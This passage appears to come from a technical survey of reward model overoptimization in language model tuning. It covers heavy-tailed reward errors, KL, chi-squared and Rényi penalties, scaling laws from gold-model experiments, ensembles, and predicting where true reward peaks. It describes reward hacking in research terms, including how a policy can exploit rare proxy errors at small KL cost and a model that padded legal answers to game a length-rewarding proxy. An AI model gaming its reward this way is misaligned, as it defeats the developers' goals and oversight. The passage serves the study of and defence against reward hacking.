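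Kwa and colleagues state this result as their Theorem 4 for all light-tailed V and X, which is slightly too broad. If the error is exponential with mean 1, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, so the reweighted distribution exists only for β above 1. With a standard normal V, the average V then stays below 1, the same plateau that threshold selection reaches with this error. When β is 1 or less, the penalized reward has no upper limit. The full result needs an error whose tail is lighter than every exponential, such as a normal error. With a heavy-tailed error, the penalized reward has no upper limit for any β.

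### Would training find such a model?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad models with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence will both grow during training, in which case V may grow too.

One obstacle is that training can reinforce only the outputs it samples. In the power-law example, the starting model exceeds a reward of 1,000 only once in a billion outputs, so a training run that samples ten million outputs has about a 1% chance of producing one. However, the model changes during training, and reinforcing moderately high-scoring outputs might make extreme ones more likely.

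Kwa and colleagues are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. They imagine a model that can adjust three things: the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the reward model's errors, and how extreme those errors are. At a fixed divergence, making the errors more extreme soon raises the reward more than improving quality does. For example, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average of a standard normal V by 0.55. The same divergence can instead raise the average reward by 15 if the model exploits power-law errors above 1,000, or by about 6,400 if it exploits errors above a million.

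### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

The Hill estimator, a common tool for measuring tails, takes the k highest scores in a sample, divides each by the (k+1)th highest score (the cutoff), and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x^a, the estimate approaches 1/a, which is about 0.33 for 1/x³. For a light tail, it shrinks toward zero as the cutoff rises. Researchers therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a stable level.

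Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. These scores looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimate never settled at a stable level, so they found no sign of a heavy tail. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked normal.

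Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, with a Hill estimate of about 0.20 over part of the range. That could mean a power law of 1/x⁵, but an exponential distribution with mean 1, which isn't heavy-tailed, would give about 0.18 for the top 1% of scores and 0.13 for the top 0.1%. The top 0.1% of 30,000 scores is only 30 scores, so the estimate for them has a standard error of about 0.03. The Hill estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, and that constant is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons.

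An automated search for inputs that Starling scores unusually highly also found none that would let a model raise its reward much while staying close to its starting point. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have moved the model about 13 nats from its starting point and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might find more. Random samples can't rule out such an exploit either, since an output that appears once in 5,000 texts has about a 4% chance of being absent from a sample of 16,000. They also measured the tail of U rather than that of X, and U can be light-tailed even if V and X are both heavy-tailed, though they consider this unusual.

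Scores from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family of reward models show a similar pattern. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined these scores for 5,000 sampled completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

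*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. Zhou estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is 1/a for a power law and zero for exponential and normal tails. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, disturbing one model's inputs seemed to raise its index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores between 0 and 1 also gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would normally mean an extremely heavy tail, but the indices were zero or slightly negative after Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale. Zhou notes that the problem with bounded scores doesn't affect the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who used unbounded rewards.

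The standard error formula Zhou uses gives a margin of error of about 0.12 for a tail index estimated from the top 5% of 5,000 scores, which is too wide to rule out a power law of 1/x¹⁰. With that tail, shifting 1% of outputs to rewards above 1,000 would raise the average reward by 11 while moving the model only about 0.6 nats from its starting point. But the starting model would produce such an output once in 10³⁰ tries, so a tail this hard to detect would also be very hard for training to exploit.

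### Light tails can still do harm

The largest of the newer studies suggests that dependence between the error and V may matter more than heavy tails. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

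This pattern can defeat a KL penalty even when all scores are normal. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Reweighting by exp(U/β) multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp(1/β − 0.625/β²).

The first term comes from the higher average score of correct answers and the second from the larger variance of wrong ones. The second term dominates when β is small.

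| β | KL divergence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.5 nats | 60% |
| 0.625 | 2.1 nats | 50% |
| 0.33 | 10.2 nats | 7% |

The average score rises throughout, but the share of correct answers peaks at about half a nat and falls below the baseline after about two nats. Yano and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, and those of wrong answers have the larger variance, the chance of selecting a correct answer goes to zero as n grows.

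### What clipping distorts

The simplest remedy for a heavy tail is to cap the reward. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, a model with a KL divergence of d nats from its starting point can raise the average reward by at most R√(d/2). At 0.0003 nats, the maximum gain is about 1% of the range.

A cap also limits how hard anyone can optimize. All outputs that reach the cap score the same, so the strongest possible optimization amounts to threshold selection at that level. In the earlier example where V is +1 or −1 and the error follows the 1/x³ power law, the average V is then 0.93 with a cap of 2 but only 0.03 with a cap of 100. The cap helps V only if it is low enough, and choosing it well requires knowing roughly where errors begin to dominate.

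Kwa and colleagues also consider an objective that caps the average reward, rather than each output's reward, by applying a bounded function to it and then subtracting the KL divergence. If the reward has a heavy tail, a model can bring the capped average close to its ceiling with almost no KL divergence. It can then improve the objective only by reducing the KL divergence further, which returns V to the baseline.

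Clipping can also discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Suppose a developer clips each profit or loss to at most 1. A bet with a 99% chance of winning 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 then has an average reward of 0.98, although it loses about 9 on average. Clipping does less damage when the reward was never the real goal. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1.

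### Penalizing large changes in probability

Another remedy is a penalty that increases more sharply when tuning makes a rare output much more likely. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of P/Q over the tuned model's outputs, minus 1, where P is the tuned model's probability for an output and Q is the starting model's. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of P/Q instead. In the power-law construction, χ² is close to p²/q, or 100t, so it rises from 100,000 at t = 1,000 to 100 million at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003.

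More generally, the average of any quantity can move by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. The 1/x³ reward has a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising its average by 15 requires a χ² of at least 300, no matter how the probability is redistributed. This limit requires a finite variance. If the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the same construction drives χ² to zero as well.

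Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL penalties are too weak to prevent overoptimization and propose a method based on the χ² divergence. It changes one line of direct preference optimization, which tunes a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They prove that the method works if the data cover the outputs of one good policy, even if they don't cover those of every policy it might consider. They study error from limited data, which can mislead tuning even when the error isn't heavy-tailed.

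Rényi divergences extend the idea. The Rényi divergence of order α is

log(average of (P/Q)^α under Q)/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and for α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Higher orders put more weight on large probability ratios and can handle heavier tails. If the chance that the reward exceeds x falls like 1/x^a, a limit on the divergence of order α limits the average reward when a is greater than α/(α − 1). An order above 3 is therefore enough for a 1/x^1.5 tail, for which a limit on χ² is not enough.

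Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi penalties in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The model that earns the highest reward within a Rényi limit drops every output that scores below some threshold t and reweights the others in proportion to (U − t)^(1/(α − 1)). For α = 2 this weight rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty the weight rises exponentially.

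Their Theorem 5.2 gives an explicit limit on how far the average reward can rise at a given Rényi divergence. It assumes that the chance of a reward of size x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. This assumption allows some heavy tails (those with θ below 1) but no power laws, so the theorem doesn't cover the 1/x³ example. The weaker condition above, a > α/(α − 1), covers that example when α is above 1.5.

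Best-of-n needs no added penalty of this kind, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely. Zhang and colleagues show that its Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is at most log n. Under their assumption about tails, the average reward then grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). With the 1/x³ reward, which their assumption excludes, best-of-100 raises the average from 1.5 to about 6.3, while other models with a lower KL divergence can raise it without limit.

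Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a version of the Hill estimator to choose a penalty between KL and χ² for each prompt. They report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, they use "heavy tail" differently from the theorems about heavy-tailed error, which concern rare extreme scores. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy if many outputs score near the maximum. By this definition, the tail is heavier when their tail parameter κ is 4, where 32% of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum, than when κ is 0.5, where only 0.01% do.

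### Does a stronger penalty raise the goal?

Zhang and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a proxy reward that rises without limit while the KL divergence stays small. Their theorems rule this out by bounding U from above, but they don't imply that V rises.

In the example with V equal to +1 or −1 and a 1/x³ error, a KL penalty gives no well-defined optimum, but under a limit on χ² there is always a model that maximizes the proxy. That model's average V peaks at about 0.85 when χ² is about 2. As the limit loosens, it falls to 0.20 at a χ² of about 3,800 and eventually returns to 0. Limiting χ² is therefore an improvement, but someone still has to choose a tight enough limit.

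Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a result about V itself. Let r be the correlation between U and V in the base distribution, and measure gains in standard deviations of that distribution. Then

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

The square root is the most that the part of U uncorrelated with V can contribute to the gain in U. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, it equals 0.6. If U has risen by 0.9, V must have risen by at least 0.375. If U has risen by 0.5, V may have fallen by up to 0.125. The result doesn't assume independence, and its only condition on the tails is that the variances are finite.

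The inequality doesn't guarantee that any model can achieve a positive gain. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers to easy questions, which are usually correct, but its scores are unrelated to quality among answers to the same question. U and V are correlated across the dataset, but tuning can't change which questions people ask, so raising U doesn't improve V.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared penalties in experiments, including tuning a language model and controlling insulin doses for simulated patients. In the language experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. They applied each penalty either to the model's choice of actions or to its visit counts, which also reflect the situations those actions lead to. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two approaches are equivalent. The table shows the median true reward at the best penalty strength they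 tried.

| Penalty | Language model | Insulin control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on visit counts | equivalent to KL on actions | −48.9 |
| χ² on visit counts | equivalent to χ² on actions | −47.6 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. For the language model, the difference between KL and χ² was 0.13, which is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL results across repeated runs. For insulin control, switching from actions to visit counts mattered far more than switching from KL to χ². These results are somewhat optimistic because choosing the best penalty strength required measuring the true reward.

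Zhang and colleagues found a much larger advantage for Rényi penalties. They tuned a small language model on a reward that they had made heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. A larger reward model, not used in training, supplied the gold score. This score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and then leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw the same contrast with unaltered scores when they trained a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

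However, they used β = 1 for every order in these comparisons. The Rényi divergence between two models never decreases as the order rises, so for any given model the higher-order penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse.

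## What happens to true reward as pressure on a learned reward model rises?

Measuring how the goal V responds to optimization is expensive because people would have to judge many outputs at every level of pressure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model. They made the first systematic measurement of how V rises and falls as optimization against a learned proxy gets stronger, and most later experiments copy their design.

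### A large reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human feedback. Its score counts as V. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

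They applied pressure with best-of-n, using up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats), and with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the language model in small steps toward outputs with higher scores. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. All scores were shifted so that the starting model's outputs average zero.

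With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This pattern is an average over many instructions, and individual cases are much less regular. The table shows what best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
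| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A claim about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### Two formulas and their turning points

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score closely follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

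d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and the method.

The square root is a natural choice because, in the normal model, exponential tilting raises V in proportion to d. The term αd is therefore the kind of gain we would expect with ordinary noise, and the β term measures how far V falls short of it.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the location of the maximum, as the maximum score.) The curve returns to the baseline at d = α/β, twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence.

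For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to the baseline at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so the coefficients in this table are only illustrative.

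| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.25) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the turning point | 4 nats (n = 147) | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the turning point | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence at the return to baseline | 16 nats (n = 24 million) | 403 nats |

The turning point in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in the coefficients can move it a lot. Lowering β by 10% raises it from 55 to 106 nats, but raises the best-of-n turning point only from 4 to 4.9 nats.

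Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very weak optimization, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but this version extrapolated much worse.

If extrapolated, both formulas imply unbounded harm, since V falls without limit as d grows. In the best-of-n example, V would drop below the baseline only after 24 million draws, 400 times as many as in the experiment.

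### Reinforcement learning spends more KL divergence

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in the gold score. Real training evidently falls well short of exponential tilting, the theoretical optimum. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting either score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the pressure different methods apply.

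The two methods look more alike when we plot the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first gains less gold score per point of proxy score, but its gold score peaks higher.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings.

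### Larger proxies and more data

For both methods, β falls smoothly as the proxy grows, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fits proxies of every size, so a larger proxy helps only by lowering β, which makes true reward peak later and higher.

More preference data also raised the gold score and weakened the decline, though the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Reusing the same data barely helped. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average prediction error of 0.686 after one pass through the data and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered the error to 0.655.

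Gao and colleagues saw no sign that a larger language model exploits the proxy faster, but they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

### Do the coefficients measure regressional and extremal failure?

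Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional failure, or selection for noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

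For the second part, they argue that noise alone should not make V fall. They prove this for a normally distributed V when the noise is independent and either normally distributed or confined to a small range. Since V did fall, either the noise breaks these assumptions or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

The labels are open to some doubt, because a good fit to a curve with two coefficients can't show which mechanism produced the curve. In the comments on Gao and colleagues' forum post about the work, one reader doubted that the effects would separate so neatly. The reply was that part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly, but the rest is "a bit blurry." For example, heavy-tailed noise counts as regressional, but its effect would appear in β because it can make V fall.

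The formula does make a prediction about retraining. Developers often collect new comparisons during tuning and train a new reward model on them. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, k rounds that cover a total distance d reach a gold score of

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The best distance and the peak gold score are then both k times as large as with one round, because each round repeats the first one's gain. This is clearly too optimistic for large k, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the decline shrank from round to round as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting tuning from the original model each time was the most reliable approach, although it left less room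 for optimization.

### What a gold model can stand for

A gold model provides cheap and consistent labels, so researchers can use it to measure how a proxy drifts away from a known target, but they can't use it to detect errors that it shares with the proxy. In the riddle above, the gold model rated the claim about potholes higher than the sponge answer, so by the experiment's own standard, choosing among 30,000 answers worked better than choosing among ten.

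Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, for instance when people choose answers that only look right. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they probably share some errors, in which case real quality may peak before the gold score does. The experiment's labels are also unrealistically clean, since human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.

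Human judges have confirmed the basic pattern in at least one experiment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that with ordinary PPO, the proxy score rose throughout training, while human ratings had improved by step 79 but dropped severely by step 158. With so few measurements, the peak could be almost anywhere between the start and step 158, but the decline can't be an artifact of a gold model because humans rated the outputs.

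### Tuning without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the problem persists when there is no separate reward model to exploit. It examines direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

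The experiments used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, tuned on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model near its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With a loose constraint, the largest models often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the decline.

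Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't favor either formula. Each win rate comes from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points.

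They attribute the decline to how little the training data constrain the model. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contain one judgment that the first is better than the second and one of the reverse. DPO then only requires the model to give these two answers equal probability. A model that gives each a probability of 50% meets this requirement, but so does a model that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training can move probability to unjudged answers without penalty.

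*RePO* (2025) found the same pattern with a method that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. Moderate filtering of the training pairs raised GPT-4 win rates, but excessive filtering lowered them.

### Ensembles and shared errors

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should make each one harder to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tried a simple version of this and got good results, though a commenter on the 2022 work had predicted that it would do poorly.

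They repeated the earlier design with openly available models, using proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models, and they compared three ways to combine the scores:

- **Mean:** Take the average score.
- **Worst case:** Take the lowest score.
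- **Uncertainty-weighted:** Take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance among the five scores.

Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 1 and a fifth mistakenly gives it 11. The mean score is 3, so the mistake still makes the answer look good. The worst-case score is 1. The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is 16 here, so a multiplier of 0.5 gives −5.

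For best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, gold scores didn't decline with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted method, but they did with the mean when labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but didn't remove it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with almost no loss of gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the score.

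These methods don't help when all the models are wrong in the same way. If all five give the bad answer a score of 11, the variance is zero and every method returns 11. Coste and colleagues state that the worst-case method requires at least one model that does not overestimate the reward.

Shared errors limit how much averaging reward models can help. Suppose V has a variance of 1, and each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each normal with a variance of 0.5. One model then has a correlation of 0.71 with V. Averaging five models raises this to 0.79, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 0.82.

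The five models in the experiment by Coste and colleagues probably share some errors, because they started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the data. The reversed labels were chosen at random. If annotators instead consistently preferred confident answers, all five models would probably learn that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude in the title of their paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

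In ensembles that need less compute, the members share even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of true reward with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. It then reduced overoptimization with a single network that produces three separate scores. An error in the shared part of the network would affect all three.

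### Newer models and checkable answers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scaled up this experimental design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They tested each proxy on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. As they increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score reached by best-of-n kept rising, but at a slowing rate. This also held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. Their analysis concerns the height of the peak, so it provides less evidence about the decline after it.

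Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a handwritten formula, not a learned reward model. It rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The model had to end each response with a line stating yes or no, but the proxy rewarded responses longer than the 256-token limit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, and the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Of the roughly 35 questions the trained model answered, it got 66% right, compared with 56% before training.

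Whether this counts as a collapse depends on how V scores a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as an error. Sahoo and Shenk also defined a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their percentages imply that this measure fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the original model was barely better than chance. There was also no clear initial rise, which is unsurprising because the proxy never measured correctness.

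A reward based on checkable answers can also capture only part of the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a reward for correct final answers does not measure how a model reached them, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can score as well as a valid argument.

### Why does V fall if the error has a light tail?

These curves conflict with the theory for independent errors, in which a light-tailed error should not cause a lasting decline in V. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they examined, yet V falls in experiments with similar models.

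Their preferred explanation is that the error depends on V, and a short calculation shows that dependence can be enough. Suppose the proxy score U has a standard normal distribution, and the average V among outputs with score u is au − bu². Exponential tilting that shifts the scores up by s standard deviations raises the average V by as − bs². Since s is √2 times d, this equals

d(√2·a − 2b·d).

This is the best-of-n formula, with α = √2·a and β = 2b. Best-of-n sampling gives a curve of roughly the same shape. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the values from the earlier example of extremal failure, V peaks at 12.5 nats. The error in that example has a light tail. If the error were normal and independent, b would be zero and V would have no peak.

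Kwa and colleagues list two other possibilities. The first is that openly available reward models do have heavy tails, which a better search for high-scoring outputs would reveal. This could explain a decline in reinforcement learning, where the model can move toward outputs it would almost never have produced at the start. It explains a decline in best-of-n less well, because best-of-n only chooses among samples from the starting model. An exploit too rare to appear in a few thousand samples can't lower the average V of the highest-scoring one.

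The second possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones don't. But Coste and colleagues observed the decline with proxies based on Pythia, the open model family that one of Kwa and colleagues' two reward models was also based on. This evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody has reported the tails of the exact proxies that showed the decline.

Comparing V with the baseline is another way to tell the explanations apart. Best-of-n can't push V below the baseline when the error is independent, so a best-of-n curve that clearly drops below it would prove that the error isn't independent. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, tuning a language model without a penalty pushed the gold score below its starting level. But those experiments used reinforcement learning, which can change a model in ways that don't depend on the score alone, so the guarantee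 about best-of-n doesn't strictly apply.

The most direct evidence for dependence comes from Yano and colleagues, who found that reward models' scores often vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones.

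## Can the turning point be predicted before it is reached?

Someone deciding how hard to optimize needs to know where V will start to fall. The curves fitted by Gao and colleagues locate this turning point only after someone has measured gold scores over a range of optimization pressures. The geometric stopping rule requires a reliable bound on the angle between proxy and goal. Researchers have more recently tried calibrating on a sample of goal scores, comparing the scores of right and wrong answers, and calculating how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support.

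### Calibrating on a sample of goal scores

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n and similar methods that select among a model's outputs without retraining it. According to its Theorem 1, the average V either moves in one direction as pressure increases or turns exactly once. This would make the best level of pressure easier to find, because once the average V began to fall after rising, it would never rise again. The theorem requires that V be bounded and that stronger selection steadily shift weight toward higher proxy ranks, as it does in best-of-n.

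These conditions are not enough. Suppose V is 1 for options ranked between 30% and 70% on the proxy and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average V is 0.41 for a single draw, 0.42 for the best of two, 0.12 for the best of 10 and 0.63 for the best of 100, so it has two turning points. The proof relies on a theorem that limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but here the function changes with n, the number of draws.

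The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the average V at each proxy rank turns at most once. Let m(q) be the average V at rank q. If we treat n as continuous, the average V of the best of n draws changes with n at the rate

∫ m′(q) · qⁿ · (−ln q) dq.

Suppose m rises up to some rank and falls above it. The lower ranks then contribute positively to this integral and the higher ranks negatively. Raising n shrinks qⁿ faster at lower ranks, so the negative part grows relative to the positive part. The rate can therefore switch from positive to negative, but not back. The earlier example of an error that is either +10 or −10 doesn't meet this condition, because its m rises, falls and rises again.

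Khalaf and colleagues list four ways average V can change as selection strengthens: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They say the slopes of m at the lowest and highest ranks determine which occurs. The slope at the highest ranks determines whether average V rises or falls under very strong selection, but the slope at the lowest ranks doesn't determine whether it rises or falls at first. If m(q) = q(1 − q)³, for example, m increases at the lowest ranks, yet average V falls from 0.050 with one draw to 0.033 with the best of two.

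Their method, HedgeTune, takes a set of options with both proxy and goal scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the number of draws, n, at which the average V stops rising. In their simplest example, V is proportional to q¹²(1 − q), where q is the rank, and is scaled to peak at 1. The average V is 0.19 for one draw, peaks at 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws and falls to 0.27 at 100. HedgeTune finds this peak exactly, but in this example it is given the full relationship between V and rank.

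They also tested the approach on language models. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately made the proxy wrong at the top of its range. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a softer version that draws n options and chooses among them at random, favoring those with higher proxy scores. Even when only the top 5% had wrong scores, the softer version, when well tuned, achieved about 10% more expected reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 draws upward.

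In another experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. V sometimes rose and then fell, sometimes fell from the start, and sometimes improved only after many draws. The method could find good settings when goal scores were available, but they don't report choosing n on one set of prompts and testing it on another. They suggest getting the goal scores from a language model or a reward model that is too expensive for routine use.

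*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. It predicts best-of-n curves for personalized writing tasks, with V measured by word overlap with a reference text. It sets one scale factor for each task from the curve a perfect selector would achieve, then measures four properties of each reward model on validation data. The average error across 15 combinations of task and reward model was 2.9%. The two poorest fits were cases of extreme reward hacking, where the curves were nearly flat and mostly reflected sampling noise. The test stopped at 30 draws, so it gives no evidence about later turning points.

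### A race between right and wrong answers

For problems with checkable answers, Yano and colleagues model best-of-n accuracy as the probability that the highest-scoring right answer among the n scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one.

Accuracy rises from one draw to two if a random right answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time, which depends on typical answers. After very many draws, accuracy depends instead on whether right or wrong answers have the thicker upper tail of scores. Combining these two conditions gives four patterns, which match the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues list.

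| | Right answers have the thicker upper tail | Wrong answers have the thicker upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers usually score higher | Accuracy rises toward 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls toward zero |
| Wrong answers usually score higher | Accuracy falls, then rises toward 100% | Accuracy falls toward zero |

If both groups have normally distributed scores, the means determine the row and the standard deviations determine the column. The pattern with a turning point occurs when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation.

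The formula for the crossover uses an approximation for large n. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting this equal for right and wrong answers gives

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)).

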